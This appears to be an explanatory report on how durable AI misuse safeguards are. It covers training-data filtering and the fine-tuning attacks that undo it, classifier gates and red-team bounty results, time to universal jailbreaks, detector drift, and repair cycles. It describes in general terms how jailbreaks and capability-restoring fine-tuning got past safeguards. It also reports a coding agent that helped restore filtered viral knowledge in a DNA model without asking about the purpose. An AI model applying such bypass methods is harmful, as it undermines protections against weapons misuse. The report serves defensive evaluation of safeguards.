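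An attack might cost less than these prices, since the researchers tried only one kind and think cheaper ones are plausible. It might also cost more, because they left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, an omission they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. They measured the models' skill with viral proteins but did not estimate how much harm that skill could do.

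Language models appear to be about as cheap to attack. Maiwald and colleagues used the hardware times in *Deep Ignorance* to estimate that one full fine-tuning attack on its 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $50. They assume the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

At these prices, cheaper computing barely changes the risk, because few attackers who would spend $25 would be put off by $50. Falling prices matter more where a developer relies on the high cost of training a model from scratch. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and could cost as little as $50,000 in 2026. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion to build. For capabilities that depend on data of that kind, limited access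 to the data may remain a barrier for much longer than the price of computing.

Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling data. Their 650-million-parameter models became good at predicting a viral family mostly by training on that family, and learned little about it from others. An attacker without the data would have had trouble replacing it. But this protection would apply mainly to new data, because too many people already have the public sequences.

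### Whether larger models cost more to restore

The cost in the table rises steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) report what seems to be a much stronger effect. They removed medical material from the training data token by token, whereas most filters drop whole documents. They then trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, filtering slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of about 7,000.

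The 7,000-fold factor compares the training compute that filtered and unfiltered models need to predict medical text equally well. It shows how much the filter removed, but only a fine-tuning attack can measure how much work it takes to restore that knowledge. An attacker would train the model on the missing medical text, which teaches it far faster than more filtered data would. A filter can therefore cause a slowdown this large and still take little work to undo.

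Both groups found that filtering takes more away from larger models, and Anthropic reports the same pattern for GRAM in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a greater share of the original training tokens to recover, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for language models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn more from each one. The larger models did improve faster, but they started further behind. The two groups used different kinds of model and data, and neither result shows what happens in a model hundreds of times larger.

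The protein results are also less clear for the largest models than they appear in the table. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the computing needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing for each token, so its size alone could explain the whole increase, and it may have needed no more viral data than the smaller one.

If the amount of data stays the same beyond 3 billion parameters and the cost rises only in proportion to the number of parameters, a 300-billion-parameter model would cost a hundred times as much to restore as the 3-billion one, or between $4,700 and $7,900. This is a crude extrapolation over a very large gap. But the estimate is still below the $10,000 budget in the earlier chemistry assistant example, so a developer shouldn't count on size alone to make a filter durable.

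### Cheaper skill: the case of Evo 2

The history of Evo 2 shows what happened to one filter over thirteen months. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns from DNA as the protein models learn from amino acids. Its developers first described it in February 2025. They had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, out of the training data so that the model would not help anyone design human viruses.

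In November 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues published a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and applied it to Evo 2, whose training data had excluded certain viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports that the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of viruses related to the excluded ones. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted the excluded viruses about as well as harmless sequences from its original training.

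The Evo 2 researchers tested whether knowledge spreads between species, which can be much more closely related than families are, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that protein models learned little about one viral family from another. If both results hold, withholding data on a single dangerous species would do little as long as data on its close relatives stayed public.

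Wei and colleagues also looked for useful signals in the unmodified Evo 2 by fitting a simple statistical model to its internal activity. This predicted the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. That doesn't tell us how much the filter removed, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. The predictions' correlation with real measurements was only around 0.2, which they call far too low for reliable malicious use.

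Later that month, Black and colleagues reported a separate attack in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and recovered part of the missing capability. The work took James Black, an expert in the field, several weeks.

In March 2026 Righetti and colleagues tested whether someone without that expertise could repeat it. Kamile Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, worked over one weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and spent about $760, mostly on computing. The agent read the earlier paper, assembled a similar set of viruses, ran the fine-tuning and evaluated the result. It never refused or asked what the work was for. One of its mistakes wasted a training run of about eight hours, and Lukosiute had to prompt it several times before it found the cause.

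Righetti and colleagues' result was weaker than the headline suggests. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a sequence. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 for the viruses used in the fine-tuning. For a smaller set the model had not seen, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). They stopped training while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have produced a clearer result, but they haven't shown that it would.

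Lukosiute had also worked as an AI engineer, so the experiment is evidence about people who lack biological training, but much weaker evidence about people who also lack programming skills. She could build on another group's fine-tuning code, which Black did not have because the group had not yet published it. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need a controlled study with two groups. They also think the risk from the modified Evo 2 is low, since other public models already do better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

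The amount of expert labour needed to restore the capability seems to have fallen between November and March, though the two projects don't show a fall in price. The November project used an hour on one processor, which costs far less than the $760 spent in March. But the projects used different data and had different goals, and the March weekend included a practice run on harmless viruses as well as the failed run. In November a reviewer could still have believed that restoring the capability took a computational biologist several weeks. Four months later that belief was hard to defend, although nobody had changed the model and the attack itself was not new.

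Coding agents could speed up other attacks in the same way. Righetti and colleagues expect that these agents may soon automate the kind of adjustments that broke TAR and RepNoise. If a safety argument includes a specialist's salary in the recovery cost, that part of the estimate will probably go out of date first.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

An attacker doesn't have to restore the missing knowledge if the model can look it up. *Deep Ignorance* showed in open-book tests that a filtered model can use a passage it is given. In the first half of 2026, two researchers publicly disagreed about how much this should count against filtering.

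Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against filtering training data as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering is appealing, because a model that doesn't know a subject can't help with it even after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights. But Anthropic had found that a narrow filter, aimed only at weapons material, had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. A filter broad enough to work would probably have removed a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry and made the models much less useful to scientists.

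He also expected a filter to become more brittle as models improve, because they increasingly do their own research with tools and depend less on what they memorised in training. Anthropic had tried also filtering the material its models find, but this did not give enough assurance. He preferred classifier gates, which the company can update when a new attack appears.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the post but thought people needed more evidence before they gave up on filtering. He wanted to know how carefully Anthropic had filtered, what tests it had used, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In his own project, replacing the removed documents with extra text on general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also suggested that a company could build a filtered model for nearly everyone and a version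 with the missing material added back for registered scientists.

O'Brien's questions are fair, because Anthropic has not published the experiments behind Wei's account. The company's published result, from Chen and colleagues in August 2025, looked more favourable, but they used a weak model and tested no attacks. However, O'Brien mainly asks how precise a filter can be and leaves the argument about tools largely unanswered.

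Much of the disagreement depends on who holds the weights. Anthropic runs its own models, so it can put a classifier gate around them and inspect what they retrieve, and a filter then adds less. O'Brien was thinking mainly of open-weight models, whose developers cannot use a gate instead of a filter, however strong the argument about tools is against filtering.

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had moved closer to Wei's view of tools. O'Brien (2026) now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture". He attributes his earlier view, that a model adds little for an attacker who has a search tool, to the chatbots of 2025. He can program, but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. An attacker who can read a paper unaided may get similar help applying it.

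The original paper's experimental results have not changed, but the argument from them to a low estimate of risk has weakened. A reviewer who reruns the old test would miss this because the score would be the same.

A developer can partly limit this weakening by testing the model at release with good search tools and the best documents an attacker could plausibly collect. The result should stay valid longer than a closed-book score, because the test already includes some of the help an attacker could add later. It won't cover documents that nobody has written yet, or a newer agent that does the reading and planning itself and consults the filtered model only for a specialised step.

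### Stronger general elicitation

Some techniques get more out of a model without targeting a safeguard. The evidence on these techniques is the thinnest, partly because developers seldom publish tests of how much a determined group could get out of a filtered model. OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the model's training data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o.

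*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at a task) and let it browse the web. This is a harder test than fine-tuning on papers, because the model learns to carry out tasks and look up facts it lacks. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

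The test was a good one for its date, but it relied on the training environments, agent software and search tools of mid-2025. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can repeat the exercise with newer tools, and the comparison with o3 doesn't show how far they would get. OpenAI's result gives a lower bound on what the model can do, and strong reason to think that its true limit in 2025 was not much higher.

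Elicitation can also recover part of a removed capability using data that the filter allowed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. The agreement between its predictions and the laboratory results for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model had any such training. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so the filter still had an effect. But an attacker with no viral data could have recovered a good part of the removed capability.

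Filtering results from an older model also become weaker evidence when a developer applies them to a newer, more capable one. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so general improvement between generations had more than offset the effect of filtering.

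## What does a red-team test of a classifier gate show on the day it is run?

Providers of hosted models usually test their classifier gates by paying people to get past them. Anthropic, which chose gates over data filtering for its own models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of such tests. They show how far a particular group got against a particular gate and how long the group spent trying.

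### How a gate works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate with two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic trained further for the job. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the gate should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers varied the language and wording, added model-generated attacks, and mixed in plenty of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn where the boundary lies.

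The input classifier reads the whole request before the main model answers. If it finds nothing to block, the main model starts writing, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token. The score *p*ₜ estimates, from the first *t* tokens, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The gate stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ goes above a threshold *τ*, even if all the earlier scores were low. This lets users read the answer as it appears, but the gate can't remove text already on the screen.

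Lowering *τ* reduces the false negative rate, the share of attacks that the classifier lets through, but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Neither rate means much without the other, because a gate that blocks everything has no false negatives.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks had got past this design because an answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the request. They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then reads the request and answer together as the main model writes the answer.

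The exchange classifier took 50% more computing than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe, which needs much less, in front of it. The probe takes the numbers in the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers average the score over a run of tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off the gate. They estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

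In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends those that score high enough to a separate classifier. The final score then weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. About 5.5% of real traffic reached this second stage. The probe can be oversensitive because an alarm at the first stage doesn't block the user. The two also tend to miss different attacks. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

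### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security faults. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the gate protected, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. Of 800 applicants, the researchers invited 405, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the group spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

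A language model graded the answers. For each question, the researchers had collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the key information in them. An answer earned points for each listed item it contained, and passed if it scored at least half the unguarded answers' average. For most of the programme, participants could see which answers had passed and then try once more.

None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine contained passing answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gives. By that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The gate did leak, much more on some questions than on others. The easiest question was answered in more than thirty reports and the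 hardest in four. The researchers think the scores exaggerate the leak, because the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading and got answers less useful than their scores suggest.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a classifier failure. But a reviewer assessing the deployed system should count it, because an attacker would still have received the answers.

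The prototype was also too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In their summary, Sharma and colleagues report the thousands of hours of red teaming alongside a 0.38 percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computing, but those two figures belong to a later version. That version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and was tested only with automated attacks. It stopped over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model's own training. The rise in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations and was larger for questions about chemistry. The paper therefore shows that one gate withstood a long human attack and that another was practical to deploy, but not that any single gate did both.

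A public trial soon afterwards gave a less reassuring result. According to the post that accompanied Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to get eight questions past a gate meant to block content about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight through in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The grader made mistakes here too, though Anthropic found that only 0.26% of its decisions would have changed if it had worked properly.

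Anthropic points out that its test helped the attackers in two ways. The automatic grader immediately told them whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious users. The first is a good reason to expect a real attacker to need longer. How much the second matters depends on how quickly Anthropic would notice and respond, which the test didn't measure.

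These results also show why a long test without a breach is hard to interpret. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at a constant rate of one per 1,600 hours of effort, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none about one time in twenty. But the rate is unlikely to be constant, since the public trial had no complete success for five days and then four in two days. The participants may have been learning from their failures, and Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day.

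Total hours also don't show how long each person worked. Active participants in the first programme spent 26 hours each on average, and those in the public trial spent about 11. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of connected work, a large group who each try for a day or two could easily miss it.

### The 2026 tests

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method, with eight questions and top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk breach if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. They compared four gates. The first was a new version of the two-classifier design from 2025.

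| Gate | Model it guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, 2025 design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
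| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last gate, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many people took part. The one high-risk breach took 30 hours to find, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that this gate would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the gate refused about 0.05% of requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false positive rate is probably no higher than that.

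The savings in computing are large and well supported, but the evidence that the last gate is harder to breach is weaker than the table suggests. If it were as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk breaches on average and, assuming breaches occur independently, one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the last gate and the two before it could easily be due to chance. The new design may well be stronger, since it fixes a known weakness, but one breach is too few to show by how much.

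For the last two gates, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their attacks more effective. But they paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so some participants may have stopped pursuing attacks that would have counted as high-risk without being universal. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

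An attacker who breaches the gate doesn't necessarily get the main model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had got past the 2025 design on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The researchers are only partly reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that lowers the model's accuracy less.

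### Time to the first universal jailbreak

Another way to measure a safeguard is to record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Every system would therefore have failed a pass-or-fail test, but the time needed still separates weak systems from strong ones. This time measures all the safeguards around a model, including its own training to refuse, not just the classifiers.

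AISI's experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the red team had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so the forty-fold difference in time reflects the effort of finding them.

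The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The two results don't clearly support that description, because AISI doesn't name the systems and the newer one may not be a successor to the older. The figures show that one product was much better defended than another when AISI tested it, but not how well either gate held up over time. Measuring that would require equally skilled people to attack an unchanged gate again later, using the methods available by then.

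The time to a first jailbreak is also a poor guide to the time to a second. As with attacks on knowledge removal, only the first attacker has to discover the method, and anyone who learns of it could presumably repeat it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness.

A single search also doesn't show how much the time varies, since another expert might have needed three hours, or thirty. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is looking for better ones. He still thinks the progress is real, and attributes it more to the money and work companies have put into safeguards than to smarter models. AISI's data support this attribution. In a public competition, differences in the models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

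The published results from 2026 continue in the same direction. In February, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried from OpenAI's list, including tasks that the model carries out over many steps. The six hours can't sensibly be compared with the seven hours for biology in 2025, because the products and subjects both differ.

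Developers now automate much of the search as well. OpenAI reports in the system card for its next model, *GPT-5.6*, that it spent over 700,000 processor-hours, or about eighty years on one processor, looking for universal jailbreaks. This shows that OpenAI searched hard, but a reviewer can't convert processor-hours into expert hours, because a program may try millions of variations on a known idea without finding a different idea that a skilled person would think of in an afternoon.

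### What the date of a test fixes

The skill of the red team probably matters more than its size. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a single jailbreak that got full answers to every question past the two-stage exchange classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for that gate, using automated tools and substantial effort. Publishing only the bounty result would have been accurate, but it would have made the gate seem more robust than it was.

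Payment also affects the result. Sharma and colleagues paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and they acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks if they had had more reason to continue. Someone who wants to cause harm may be more motivated than a contestant trying to win $15,000, but he may also be less skilled and has nobody to grade his answers. A test report should say who the attackers were, what they stood to gain, how much they knew about the gate and what feedback they received, because 3,000 hours of testing could be very different depending on these details.

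A red team can use only the methods it knows or can invent by the time it finishes, so a later test may give a different result. In the first bounty programme for the two-classifier design, nobody found a universal jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues later tested their own version, participants found four that got past it on every question, after 27 hours of work on average. Better methods may be part of the reason, but the second gate was also much more permissive, refusing less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic compared with 44% for the first. Because the gates differed, we can't tell how much of the change in results came from the passage of time.

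The result also applies only to one version of the classifier, with one threshold and one set of surrounding software. Even an improvement makes the earlier test less relevant. The Decoder reports that after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore described a version that OpenAI had already replaced, probably with a stronger one. This is one reason a provider has to keep gathering new evidence that a gate works.

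The test result also depends on the model being guarded. A linear probe reads the internal activity of the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new probe when the model changes. A separate classifier is easier to carry over to a new model, but may no longer be good enough. AISI warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the main model understands things that its weaker monitor does not. A breach of a stronger model can also do more harm, because the leaked answers can give an attacker better help. How much risk is reduced by requiring a given amount of attacker effort has to be calculated separately.

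Finally, a test covers only the subjects the red team asked about. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had concentrated on biology, and a reader who saw only the biology result might have thought the whole model was hard to misuse. AISI found uneven coverage even within a single category, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. The number of successful reports varied more than sevenfold across their own ten questions, so swapping a few easy questions for hard ones could have changed the result even if the gate stayed the same.

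## Why must gate evidence be renewed, and how is that done?

To find out how fast a red-team result goes out of date, researchers have to leave a gate unchanged and test it against attacks from later months. This requires a collection of dated attacks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled one from 2023, the first full year when many people traded jailbreaks online.

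### How an unchanged detector ages

The collection contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from people using a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked these by hand because the existing labels were unreliable. Most of the other 3,000 are simulated. To simulate them, the researchers took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and drew ten for each day. Some draws favoured the most popular jailbreaks and others favoured those gaining votes fastest. The dates of the simulated attacks are therefore estimates, based on votes, of when people were using them.

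Piet and colleagues trained a small language model on the first month of data to recognise jailbreaks from the request alone, then left it unchanged for nine months. With the threshold set so that it wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A provider still relying on the first month's result at the end of the year would have expected 2 in every 1,000 attacks to get through, when the actual number was 55.

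The researchers also tried retraining the detector every week. The current version labelled that week's requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and they trained the next version on all the labelled requests collected so far. Nobody checked the labels after the first month. The false negative rate averaged 0.3% over the nine months, compared with about 4% for the unchanged detector at the same false positive rate. Weekly retraining with correct labels did no better.

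Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly. The old detector could recognise most of each week's new jailbreaks because they resembled earlier ones, so the next version could learn what was new about them. But the method needs a good first detector. The table gives false negative rates when the detector wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless requests.

| Data for the first version | Retraining | Missed with own labels | Missed with correct labels |
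|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | None | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining the detector every two months on its own labels gave no benefit when it started with only a week of data. A provider can therefore retrain a gate on schedule and still have one that is no better than the old one.

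A reviewer can't apply the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% to a gate in 2026. The attacks in the experiment are old, handwritten and limited to a single message each. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, whereas someone attacking a real gate can see when it blocks them and try something else. The experiment shows that a detector gets worse even when nobody is trying to defeat it, because people move on to other jailbreaks. A gate with determined opponents will probably decline faster and less smoothly.

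The retrained detector was also poor at recognising unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from their collection. Of the jailbreaks that got a harmful answer from the model, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Self-labelling can't correct this, because a detector that mistakes a new attack for a harmless request will label it harmless, and the next version will be trained on that label. The provider needs another way to learn about new attacks.

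### How providers find new attacks

One way is to look at what a request achieves instead of how it is worded. Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to do this. It picks out requests that received a harmful answer and separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question. It then tries that jailbreak with ten other harmful questions and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks that had worked, and did not get worse over the ten months.

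On the main collection, the monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1%, which is too high for automatic use. If 100 of a million requests were successful jailbreaks, analysts would receive about 96 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. The researchers suggest using the monitor to show possible new threats to people, who could then add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

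Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) is the best public description of such a system in a commercial product. It was published when the company released Claude Opus 4 with a gate against biological weapons. The gate has to decide while the user waits, but Anthropic also runs monitors that read conversations afterwards. These monitors are more accurate because they can use more time and computing, but they run too late to block an answer. They help the company estimate how often the gate misses attacks and how often it blocks legitimate work.

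Anthropic also pays people to report breaches. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a gate the company had not yet released. The programme moved to the deployed gate when Opus 4 came out. A continuing bounty gives Anthropic a regular check on its gate. It also gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling or sharing it, provided the reward competes with what they could otherwise get for it.

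Some jailbreaks will still reach other people before they reach Anthropic, so it pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login credentials. The credentials matter because Anthropic lets some vetted users work without the classifiers, and an attacker who stole one of their accounts might not need a jailbreak.

Government testers are another source. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from the American and British government institutes built an automated system that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic is using the result to strengthen its safeguards. Outside testers are valuable because they don't share all the developer's assumptions about where an attack will come from.

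### From a report to a repaired gate

When a report comes in, the provider must confirm that the attack works and that the answers would help someone. A jailbreak can get past a gate and still produce poor answers, as the 2025 bounty tests showed. The provider must then decide how urgent the repair is.

In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

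Such a rating can go out of date. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise, for example when someone publishes a technique that only a trusted researcher had known. A provider that had put off a repair because the technique was secret would then have to reconsider.

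To repair the gate, the provider has to teach it about an attack from perhaps one or two examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible. They used six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that checked requests. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy. In a step they call proliferation, another language model then wrote variants that used the same strategy to ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

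The researchers compared five ways of using the variants. The best was to fine-tune the classifier on them together with ordinary harmless requests. After the defence had seen one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. To imitate attackers who adapt, they also tested altered versions of each strategy that the defence had not seen. These succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

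Most of the gain came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a better model to write the variants also helped this method, but less than writing more of them.

The fifteenfold figure is more relevant to a real gate than the 240-fold one, because attackers rarely repeat a blocked attack unchanged. But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired gate and look for an alteration it misses. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. They also assume that someone has already noticed a successful attack, so the experiment measures how well a provider can repair a known weakness once it has an example.

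Anthropic cites this research as an important reason to believe it can repair its deployed gate quickly. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic set a target of strengthening the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on how serious it is. The company expected its new bounty programme to provide data on actual repair times, and a reviewer should ask for those times.

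Retraining can also make a gate worse, so the provider has to test the new version against old attacks and harmless requests before using it. Piet and colleagues found this when they tried to reduce the computing needed for weekly retraining. In one version, they retrained the detector only on the half of the data it was least sure about, and it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for the unchanged detector. In another, they retrained only the final part of the model, and self-labelling lowered the share it caught from 96.4% to 95.6%. The differences are small and the researchers ran these versions only once, but the results show that weekly retraining doesn't guarantee improvement.

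A repair can also succeed by blocking too much. Peng and colleagues limited this by adjusting the threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate the same. Their best method increased refusals only slightly on a set of ordinary chatbot requests. But they had trained the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection, which they concede may partly explain the small increase. A provider should therefore check a repaired gate on harmless requests of a different kind, especially those close to the restricted subject, such as a student's questions about viruses.

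Finally, a red team has to attack the new version. The repair may block every variant in the training data and still miss a slightly different attack, or it may have opened a new weakness. Only this step renews the evidence about how much effort a breach takes.

### Breaches that nobody notices

The cycle depends on someone noticing a breach. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak has no reason to report it, and may use it sparingly to avoid attention. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 suggests that even the best-defended systems have unreported weaknesses.

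*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* gives a rough idea of how much a second layer of monitoring can miss. Of the jailbreaks that got past the retrained detector, 57% led the model to give a harmful answer. Active monitoring could detect three quarters of those but missed the rest, even though no attacker in the experiment was trying to hide.

This makes a count of known breaches hard to interpret. Suppose the monitors record three breaches in a month. If they detect 75% of all breaches, the true number is probably about four. If the attacks are unfamiliar and the monitors detect only 10%, it is closer to thirty. The provider can estimate the detection rate for known attacks by running some itself and counting how many the monitors detect, but it has to guess the rate for attacks that nobody at the company has thought of. A month with no recorded breaches is good evidence only if the provider can also show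 that its monitors would have detected any that occurred.

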